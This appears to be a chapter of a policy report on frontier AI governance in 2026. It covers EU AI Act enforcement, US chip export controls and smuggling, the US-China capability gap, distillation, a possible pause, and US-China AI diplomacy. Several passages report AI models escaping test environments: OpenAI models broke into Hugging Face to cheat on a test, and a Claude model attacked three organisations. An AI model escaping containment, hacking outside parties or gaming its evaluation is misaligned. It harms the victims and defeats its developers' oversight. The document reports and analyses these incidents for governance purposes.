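For the first year, the European Commission could not punish anyone. It promised signatories that it would treat incomplete compliance as good faith, and developers that had placed models on the market before August 2025 got until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Its *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* took effect eight days later and sets out how the Commission gets access to a model, appoints independent experts and conducts a case that may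 end in a fine.

Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers began. Some months earlier, Pisonero Hernández put the whole AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, at 140 people, 40 of them working on AI safety. That is few people to check the work of several of the world's richest companies. The Office can partly make up for the shortage by demanding documents, which leaves most of the work to the companies. But it needs skilled testers to judge whether the documents are right, and Virkkunen expects extra testing capacity, especially for cybersecurity, only by 2027.

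On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU and saw both periods from their side, describes a sharp change from the cooperative first year. Providers of the most advanced models received additional questions about systemic risk. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. A company can be fined just for refusing to answer, so the Office doesn't first have to prove that the company's model is dangerous.

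### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The first hard case came before the powers began. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not know whose. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). Two models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had escaped from a test environment through an unknown flaw in another company's software, then broken into Hugging Face to cheat on the test. Anthropic also disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

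Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face intrusion from a company blog post and called for the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Benifei may have been wrong about the blog post. Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the hack under the AI Act. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* quotes a Commission official as telling reporters on 31 July that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission before their incidents became public. If so, the EU had early information about American laboratories but still depended on the companies to provide it.

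Lawyers disagree about whether the incidents fall under the law's exemption for testing before a model reaches the market. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters argues that OpenAI's test is exempt and that the duty to report serious incidents applies only to models already on the market. On this view, the law itself creates the reporting gap, because developers run their most demanding tests before release. Küsters points to aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as scheduled ones.

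The Commission has a reasonable reply for at least one of the models. GPT-5.6 Sol was available in Europe by the time the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, an association of small technology companies, wrote about the case. The Alliance argues that OpenAI therefore had duties to secure the model and report incidents, though this may depend largely on whether the model was already on sale during the intrusion. The EU AI Act's *Article 55* also requires providers to assess risks that stem from a model's development, which could include testing. The argument is weaker for the other model, which OpenAI had not released. The exemption does exclude tests "in real world conditions", but it would be hard to call an unintended escape such a test.

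On 9 October the Commission's scientific panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of their models. OpenAI and Anthropic had both handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these documents insufficient, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. It formally requested more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected organisations in the EU.

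By 6 December the Commission was assessing the replies and preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays Bloomberg's report that the Commission might treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the courts accept this theory, the EU will gain some authority over what American developers do in their own laboratories, as long as they also sell in Europe.

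### Changes outside Europe

Clear cases of an EU rule changing a frontier developer's conduct worldwide are hard to find. One candidate is from 2023, when Italy's privacy regulator acted against ChatGPT and OpenAI withdrew it from Italy for about four weeks. A few days before ChatGPT returned, OpenAI gave users everywhere a setting that kept their conversations out of its training data. The timing suggests a connection, but Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told Reuters that the company had been preparing the feature for months and that it was not a response to the ban.

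The requirement to label AI-generated content is a more recent candidate for a rule with effects outside Europe. Since August 2026 the AI Act has required machine-readable marks in this content, with some time for older systems to adapt. Over 180 organisations, including OpenAI, have signed a separate code on how to do this. OpenAI attaches both a record of a file's origin and a hidden watermark, and has extended these marks to audio. A mark added to comply with European law stays in the file when someone opens it in Boston, so the rule naturally has effects abroad. But OpenAI had begun marking images well before the requirement applied, and it could limit later additions to Europe.

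The prospect of enforcement may also have made developers more open with European officials. Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model before the Commission could demand it. Virkkunen noted at the time that access would become mandatory, where necessary, from August. But Anthropic had other reasons to make the offer, since it was already giving defenders early access to the model and wants European governments as customers.

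Defenders of the AI Act can argue that the EU gains influence from the information it collects. Companies that signed the Code must tell the AI Office how they have used a model to develop other models, and describe in broad terms how they plan to improve it over the next six months. Few governments outside the United States could otherwise learn this. With this information, a regulator can ask better questions, warn other authorities and notice when one company takes fewer precautions than the rest. The AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, who might reveal what a company left out.

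This information could in principle help with the security dilemma too. If Beijing doubts that American developers test their models, a European regulator that has examined the tests might convince it more easily than Washington could. However, the Commission has to protect the companies' confidential information, so it could share little more than its conclusions. China would also have to trust that the EU was not just helping an ally. And the Commission mainly sees what companies intend to sell, while Beijing worries at least as much about what the American armed forces are doing.

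Other countries have also adopted or considered laws that resemble the EU's. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, puts extra duties on high-impact uses and requires some foreign companies to appoint a local representative. Brazil's Senate passed a bill with graded levels of risk in December 2024. Bradford counts such imitation as part of the Brussels effect. Imitation can make a rule harder to avoid, because a company that leaves Europe will face a similar rule elsewhere. But these countries had their own reasons to regulate and borrowed selectively. Influence can also start outside the EU. Pistillo notes that California's law, unlike the AI Act, expressly covers the internal use of frontier models.

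### The Omnibus and pressure on the rules

Sceptics reply that Europe is already retreating. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law amending the AI Act, postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, it moved the date from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It also allows the Commission to reduce some duties for such products where the other laws protect people equally well.

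American pressure of the kind that followed the Google fine is a plausible cause of the delay, but Europe also had its own reasons. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which national authority would be the contact point for supervising the rules. European companies had also lobbied for simpler rules. With so many member states unready to enforce the rules, the EU might well have postponed them even without American threats.

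The Omnibus also tightened the law in one respect, banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent from December 2026. Because the Omnibus left the duties on the most advanced models unchanged, the EU has retreated most on the rules that matter least for frontier AI. Defenders of the law can take some comfort in this, but a Commission that has given way once may find it harder to refuse the next request.

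The cases against OpenAI and Anthropic will be a better test of the pressure than the Omnibus was. Both companies are American and important to Washington, and the legal argument is uncertain enough that the Commission would have a respectable excuse for dropping the cases. If the Commission opens formal proceedings and eventually orders the companies to change how they contain their models during tests, the changes will probably apply in California as well as in Europe, because the companies run the tests in California.

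## The United States in practice: controlling developers, chips and access to models

The United States is better placed than any other country to set the terms for frontier AI alone. OpenAI and Anthropic run their tests in California, where American law applies directly. According to Epoch AI, American developers made every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch's newsletter, that 72% of all the AI compute delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. The government can also act quickly, as it did in June 2026 when it took two Anthropic models off the market. Anyone trying to replace the American developers would need advanced chips, which the United States and its allies control.

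Scher and Thiergart accepted this argument for the short term, provided that export controls preserve the American lead and strong security protects the weights. So far the controls have helped preserve a lead of several months, but the security isn't strong enough.

### Where the chips come from

No country makes an advanced AI chip by itself.

| Step | Where the leading companies are |
|---|---|
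| Designing the chip | United States (Nvidia, AMD, Google) |
| Making the lithography machines that print the circuits | Netherlands (ASML) |
| Making the other factory equipment | United States, Japan |
| Fabricating the chip | Taiwan (TSMC), with a smaller share in South Korea (Samsung) |
| Making the high-speed memory | South Korea (SK Hynix, Samsung), United States (Micron) |

Nvidia's H200 is an American design that TSMC fabricates in Taiwan. The United States extends its authority to such chips through the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with American technology. TSMC has good reason to comply because it can't easily replace its American equipment and software. But the US government still needs Taiwanese companies to check who their customers are, and customs officers in third countries to notice when a shipment is diverted.

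The United States needs its partners most for controlling chipmaking equipment. In August 2026 the American think tank IFP called immersion lithography equipment, which prints circuits with deep ultraviolet light, the most significant chokepoint in making AI chips. Dutch and Japanese companies make it, and sales to China are still only partly restricted. A bill called the MATCH Act would require the US government to persuade its allies to close this gap, or to impose the controls without them. Acting alone might work legally, but it would cause a dispute with the governments whose help the policy depends on.

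The existing equipment controls have had a large effect. IFP estimates that the United States has a 50- to 100-fold advantage over China in producing AI computing power, but only about a tenfold advantage in the computing power its developers can use. Suppose American companies supply 100 units of computing power and Chinese companies supply 1 or 2. For the American advantage to fall to tenfold, 7 or 8 of the American units must reach Chinese users. Chinese developers would then get roughly 80–90% of their computing power from American chips. This estimate is rough because it leaves out all other countries and assumes that both ratios describe the same period.

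### Four years of rules and reversals

The United States began restricting these chips in October 2022 and has both tightened and loosened the rules since. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the outgoing Biden administration issued in January 2025, covered closed weights and also set up a worldwide licensing system for chips that sorted countries into tiers. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and American allies. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the long uncertainty between that announcement and the rule's formal rescission.

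President Trump decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to approved Chinese customers after meeting Xi Jinping in 2025. Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for this for months. The chips had to pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China, and the United States charged a 25% tariff on them. The US government approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

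Beijing then delayed the chips. Deliveries were still negligible in July 2026, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026). The first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company had an American licence for up to about 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). By November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter that ended in October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why.

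If engineers could connect 600,000 such chips efficiently, they could finish the 96-day training run from the earlier example in under five days. For much of 2026, the Chinese government did more than the US government to keep H200s out of mainland China. It wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology, even while they are short of computing power. This fits the earlier prediction that export controls would push China to build up its own chip industry, though the Chinese government had wanted to do that long before 2022.

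### Smuggled chips and rented chips

Smuggling is another route into China, and nobody can count smuggled chips directly. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that trade data suggest smugglers moved about $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. At the earlier price of close to $1 billion for 30,000 chips, $3 billion would buy about 90,000 chips, enough for three 96-day runs at once. But customs records show the declared value and category of goods, not whether a particular server contains a restricted chip. The true figure for Malaysia could be lower, or higher if smugglers gave false descriptions, and Malaysia is only one possible route.

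Investigations give better evidence about particular shipments, but little about the total. In November 2026, House Democrats asked for records to find out whether officials had mishandled an investigation in Singapore into diverted chips, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

Chinese companies can use restricted chips without smuggling them by renting them abroad. The White House has asserted that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia's GB300 chips in Thailand through a cloud service. IFP called Kimi K3 the best Chinese model at the time. If the White House is right, Moonshot legally trained it on chips that American rules kept out of China.

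The remote-access rule of November 2026 is meant to end this. It applies when a data centre provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. That is about 760 H200s. At the speeds used earlier, 760 chips would need five months to repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1 and more than a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. The rule therefore allows enough computing power for ordinary business but not for frontier training. Linked data centres count as one, so a company can't avoid the limit by spreading a training run over several connected sites.

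The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. The rule makes it harder for foundries to produce AI chips for designers whose real customer may be Chinese. Data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. There is no record yet of how well these measures work.

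Congress is considering location checks too. The Chip Security Act would require AI chips to verify their location, which could expose a chip that a dealer sold to Malaysia and then moved to Shenzhen. A server in Kuala Lumpur, about 2,500 kilometres from Shenzhen, would get the chip's reply after at least 17 milliseconds, which is too long for a chip that is supposed to be in the same city. But a location check would have found nothing wrong with the chips in Thailand, which were where they were supposed to be. It would also miss older chips unless somebody fitted them with an extra processor.

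Scher and Thiergart point out that even imperfect export controls have a further benefit. If the controls concentrate advanced chips in a few countries, fewer governments have to take part in a later agreement to monitor those chips.

### How many months behind

Most estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models come from Epoch AI and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre. CAISI's evaluation of May 2026 tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested another Chinese model. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch has also measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones, first overall and later on cybersecurity. This is a useful, if indirect, measure of the gap between the two countries because the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese.

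| Estimate | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best American and Chinese models, 2023–2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, spring 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber tasks |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, early 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mantell and Stewart | Open-weight and closed models on cyber tasks, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

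To get such a figure, researchers give many models the same tests and put the results on one scale. On CAISI's scale, a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves half the tasks at some level of difficulty, a model 400 points better solves about 91% of them. The researchers then find the date when American models reached the Chinese model's current level. GLM-5.2, for instance, came out in June 2026 and roughly matched GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier.

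An exact match is rare because companies release models only every few weeks or months. In an example with invented numbers, American models score 100 on 1 January and 110 on 1 June, and a Chinese model scores 105 on 1 August. The Chinese model is seven months behind when measured from the January model, which it beats, and two months behind when measured from the June model, which still scores higher. A straight line between the two American models puts it four and a half months behind. The blogger scaling01 discusses all three methods in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* and prefers fitting lines.

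The lag in Epoch's data depends heavily on how it is measured. The open-weight models that were four months behind the frontier trailed it by 8 points on Epoch's index. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take seven months. Both figures can be right if the frontier rose unusually fast in early 2026.

The choice of tests matters at least as much. On a set of advanced school mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The second comparison is more informative because developers can't train on a private test, and scores near a test's ceiling hide differences. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) claims that the best models differ in performance by only around 3%, but such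 a figure is little evidence of how many months separate them unless the tests are hard.

Kimi K3 is the best evidence that the gap had closed. In July 2026 it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see), according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, British and American government testers found it well behind on cyberattacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it gained full control of the target in none of 41 exploit tasks, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models.

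A lead of six to eight months is therefore a fair summary for 2026, though the gap is smaller or absent in particular skills. These estimates cover only models that outsiders could test. The gap between the models that each country's laboratories keep private could be larger or smaller.

### Open weights, copied answers and stolen files

A lead of this size doesn't last, partly because capabilities can spread between countries without any chips being shipped, most visibly through open-weight models. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own servers, and anyone with enough chips could have done the same. In ten tests, the model never refused to help develop software exploits, and it answered more sensitive questions about biology than the American models did. Users who run it themselves can remove its remaining safeguards. An American law that requires developers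 to build in refusals therefore protects people from misuse of a given ability only until an open-weight model has it too.

In a test by Epoch, GLM 5.3, the next model in the series, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It derived the attacks from fixes that Firefox's developers had written but users had not yet received, according to Bogaart and colleagues. The time an American lead gives defenders is useful only if they install the fixes before such models arrive.

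Distillation works even when the weights stay secret. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University picked about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen further. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 300 papers, patents and other documents, which shows that the practice has moved from such experiments into Chinese industry. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes military researchers doing the same with answers from OpenAI and Anthropic models.

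In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale in a joint advisory. Distillation is common and not itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models. American officials had already complained about it in July, at a meeting in Chengdu. Chinese officials there defended distillation as a standard technique and were open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but promised nothing specific.

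The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data. IFP cites an American industry estimate that stopping distillation could add about seven months to the American lead, widening it from eight months to around 15. But the estimate comes from companies that want protection from Chinese competitors, and nobody has published a test of how the leading Chinese models would perform without distillation.

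A rough calculation gives both sides a little support. A developer with a tenth of the compute can match today's best model once training has become ten times more efficient. That takes about two years if efficiency triples annually, the earlier estimate, or one year if it rises tenfold annually, as IFP thinks it may. The measured gap is shorter than either, so something besides this general rise in efficiency must be helping Chinese developers. They could be training on American models' answers, but the explanation could also be published research, good engineering or a decision to concentrate their chips on fewer projects.

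Chip controls can limit distillation to some extent, because a small model can't store all the knowledge in a large one. They would do much less against theft of the weights, since a thief gets the finished model and needs chips only to run it. Like Brundage, IFP thinks that AI companies can't yet stop well-resourced states from stealing weights. A data centre secure enough to resist them would cost an estimated $277–345 million at a useful scale. Though expensive for a building, this is affordable for an industry that spends about $1 billion on the chips for one large cluster. The United States could also require this security by law without other countries' agreement.

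### What binding American developers would achieve

California's law for frontier developers, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally, and protects employees who report serious dangers. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements. SB 53's largest fine is $1 million per violation, far below the hundreds of millions of euros that a large company could face in Europe.

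IFP points out that neither state's law would have required OpenAI to disclose that its models had broken into Hugging Face. European officials may therefore have had a legal claim to information about a Californian laboratory when Californian officials had no such claim.

Federal bills would go further. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would make developers report serious incidents within 72 hours, including incidents involving internal models, and send the Commerce Department regular confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. The act also includes broader regulation, according to IFP. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require a report when an internal model shows, unprompted, that it can greatly speed up AI research. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees nationwide. These reporting and whistleblower provisions would give the government information,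 but would not by themselves stop a company from training or using a dangerous model.

A US law that could stop a dangerous model would work within the United States without new verification technology, and would bind all American companies at once. In the earlier invented example, five developers each had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, for a combined chance of 9.6%. If four of them were American and a law reduced their risk to 0.2% each, the combined chance would fall to about 2.8%, provided the fifth developer's risk stayed at 2%. No other country could reduce the total risk as much by regulating only its own companies.

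The law most reduces dangers that come from being first, such as an unfamiliar model escaping its developer's control. For dangers that come from an ability becoming widely available, it mostly gives people more time to prepare. In August 2026, IFP expected Chinese organisations to be able to use a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos by the end of the year, which left about four months to prepare.

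### A pause as long as the lead

Suppose the United States stopped its developers from training more capable models for eight months, which is about the length of the US lead over China according to CAISI and IFP. On Epoch's trend, the frontier would normally rise by about 9 points in that time, slightly more than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If Chinese developers kept their usual pace, they would catch up as the pause ended.

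Both assumptions could be wrong. The gap might be anywhere from 4 to 14 months, the range Epoch has observed. If Chinese developers depend on learning from the answers of American models, they would slow down once there were no better American models to copy. The table shows the American lead at the end of the pause, with half speed as a hypothetical example of this slowdown.

| Gap when the pause begins | China at its usual speed | China at half speed |
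|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months behind | Level |
| 8 months | Level | 4 months ahead |
| 14 months | 6 months ahead | 10 months ahead |

The dispute about distillation matters for a pause as well as for trade policy. The United States can pause at less risk than the usual objection implies if the American official is right that Chinese progress comes mainly from copying, but not if it comes mainly from the Chinese developers' own engineering. People who blame distillation for the narrowing gap and also warn that China would race ahead during a pause have to explain where Chinese developers would get better answers to copy once American models stopped improving.

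During a pause, the United States would keep its chips, and American companies could keep buying their share of new ones, using them to serve customers and for safety research. The AI computing capacity added each quarter doubles about every nine months, so these companies would resume with much more compute than they had at the start and might regain a lost lead. That is somewhat reassuring if the United States could survive being a few months behind, but not if the first state to reach a certain level of AI capability could use its models to speed up research and stay ahead.

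A longer lead would make the choice easier. IFP thinks better controls on chips and equipment, combined with measures against distillation, could at best extend the American lead from eight months to more than two years. It attributes about seven of the added months to stopping distillation and "several" to the chip controls, so "several" would have to mean nine or more. The controls would also take effect gradually, and China would respond to them. Theft could erase the lead entirely, because anyone who stole the best American weights on the first day of a pause would catch up immediately and have eight months to get ahead.

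A law could end a pause automatically when an open-weight Chinese model came within, say, three months of the American frontier, so the government would not have to fix the pause's length in advance. CAISI can test each new open-weight model from China within weeks. But Chinese developers who knew about this rule could keep their best model private, and then the tests would show an American lead that no longer existed.

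## The diplomatic record: what rival governments have agreed so far

If the United States paused, China's response would depend partly on what the two governments had told each other beforehand. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. They have agreed to hold talks on AI, to set up a communication line for AI incidents and, according to the United States, to keep people involved in military decisions. Nothing they have announced limits what either country's developers may train.

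The new talks between the United States and China had few earlier agreements to build on. American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November in Lima, Presidents Xi and Biden affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the new talks began, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The Geneva dialogue did not continue after the American administration changed in 2025.

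### Beijing in May

After the Beijing summit, China's Foreign Ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the same summit covers Boeing aircraft, beef and poultry but contains nothing about AI. American officials discussed AI in interviews. Trump said he and Xi had talked about possibly working together on guardrails. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised a protocol to make sure "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

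Bessent's protocol would have been the most demanding commitment of the year. A developer that wants to keep its model from terrorists and criminals can't publish the weights. The best Chinese models are mostly open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, so the protocol would have constrained China much more than the United States. It would also have been partly verifiable, because anyone can see whether a developer has put its weights online. But the AI commitments the two governments announced in September do not include it.

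American officials gave conflicting accounts of whether the Trump-Xi summit covered chip controls. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said there had been no discussion of them, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*. Trump first said the subject "didn't come up", then that it did and that "something could happen on that". CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* observes that the summit's new Board of Trade seems to leave AI, advanced chips and export controls out of the bargaining.

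### Washington in September

The talks did take place, so China's account of May proved more accurate. *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) described them beforehand as the first official talks devoted only to AI in Trump's second term, with Bessent leading the American side. China's Commerce Ministry afterwards described them as part of the regular trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026).

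Unlike the Geneva channel, the trade consultations give the AI talks a powerful sponsor on each side and give officials a reason to meet often. But they also tie AI to a trade truce that the presidents extended by only two months in September. If the truce collapses, the AI talks may end too. Either government could also offer concessions on AI in return for lower tariffs.

On 20 September, after meeting Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York, Bessent said the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. Five days later the presidents agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", according to the seventh item of the official Chinese list in People's Daily's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The channel sounds weaker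 than the US proposal, because a notification system would presumably require each government to report incidents, while a channel only allows it to.

The White House lists the same two commitments but says both sides agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", a claim that also appears in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The English text of the Chinese list calls it AI throughout. The name hardly matters, but because each government published its own list, they may have no common text to consult if they later disagree about what they promised. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has said which incidents are serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

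Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the small steps worthwhile. One such step was an agreement to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication between the two armed forces, also without details.

### What an incident channel can test

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, likes the channel because, he argues, it doesn't require the two countries to trust each other first, only to accept that they have "shared vulnerabilities". Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, quote him alongside George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, who thinks substantive progress will come only after trust. They also recall that in 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US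 officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

A working line of communication would help most when a government can't tell an accident from an attack. This is a realistic problem because the United States and China hack each other. When reporters asked Trump in May about Chinese cyberattacks, he answered, "what they do, we do too".

Suppose an AI agent running on American servers breaks into a Chinese bank. Beijing thinks there is a 20% chance that Washington ordered the attack and an 80% chance that the agent escaped from a test, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face. It also believes that Washington would call to explain after 90% of real accidents, and would call and falsely claim an accident after 30% of deliberate attacks. (These numbers are invented.) If Washington calls, the chance that the attack was deliberate falls to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.72), or about 8%.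 If it doesn't call, the chance rises to 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.08), or about 64%.

The other side's silence is therefore more alarming once it has a line it could have used. But Washington can call only if it knows what happened, and in July, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI said its models were responsible. If companies failed to tell the government about half of their accidents, Washington could explain only 45% of all accidents. Silence should then raise Beijing's estimate only to about 24%. But Beijing might not know how little Washington hears from its companies, in which case its estimate would stay at 64%.

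Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the private sector is the missing element. A government can supply much of what is missing on its own. The incident-reporting bills before Congress would give Washington the information it needs before it calls another government, so a purely domestic law could make an international agreement work better.

Either government can test the channel by using it. Over some years, each could also learn how honest the other is about accidents by comparing the calls it received with the incidents it discovered itself. It would learn very little about the other's restraint, because a government can report every accident promptly and still train models as fast as it likes. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, kept building missiles after they opened their hotline in 1963.

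### Shenzhen in November

The two governments had scheduled the next session of the dialogue for November. Reports of the Shenzhen summit on 19 November describe the presidents' exchanges on AI but do not mention a separate session, and it remains unclear whether one took place or produced anything.

The news from Shenzhen was about military AI, and Bessent reported it the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in three ways: "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"; AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions"; and neither side should launch a major military operation without a human being involved. The first version would require human involvement even when a single drone chooses a target, while the third would allow a swarm of drones to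 choose all its own targets as long as an officer had ordered the operation.

China's account is even vaguer. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the Foreign Ministry reported that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent AI security risks together and keep the technology under human control, but it described no specific safety mechanism. Xi had said much the same in Washington in September. Bessent may have turned a general remark about human control into an agreement about weapons, or the presidents may have gone further in private.

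On the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration, which would have been an obvious place to record the understanding Bessent described. The text, reproduced in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), repeats that a nuclear war cannot be won and promises a dialogue on nuclear risks, but contains nothing about AI, not even the Lima commitment on nuclear decisions. Russia was not a party to that commitment, which may explain the omission. The Lima understanding is narrower than the one Bessent described, but it is still much better documented, since Chinese and American accounts of it agree.

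Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the new understanding would work. Verification would be very hard even if they did. A drone that waits for an operator's approval looks the same as one that doesn't, and a software update can remove the approval step overnight. Inspectors who watched an exercise would learn only how the drone behaved that day. The promise is also easy to make, because most commanders want to control their own weapons anyway, and a state that planned to break it in a war would lose nothing by making it now.

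More substantial actions that week suggested competition instead. Three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies. After the summit, Bessent said that keeping the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition. He may well be right that the two are compatible, since rivals can both want to avoid an accidental war and still race for the lead in AI.

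### The American argument about moving first

JD Vance asked whether China would pause too, and the diplomacy of 2026 has not settled the question. China's September list contains no offer to slow down if the United States does. The United States doesn't appear to have asked for one, and Trump said in Shenzhen the country opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI.

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies tried to get round this problem in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The government could start developing these tools without giving up any of its lead, and a mutual slowdown would require them anyway. The joint paper on verification by Chinese and Western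 researchers, published that November, shows that some people in both countries are willing to do this work. The letter is good evidence of widespread concern among people who build the models, but not of how a Chinese laboratory would respond.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a general pause but wants American companies to accept some delay first. In an essay published on 12 September, he called for a slowdown but warned that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the US and the world". OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a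 much stronger model to help build the next one.

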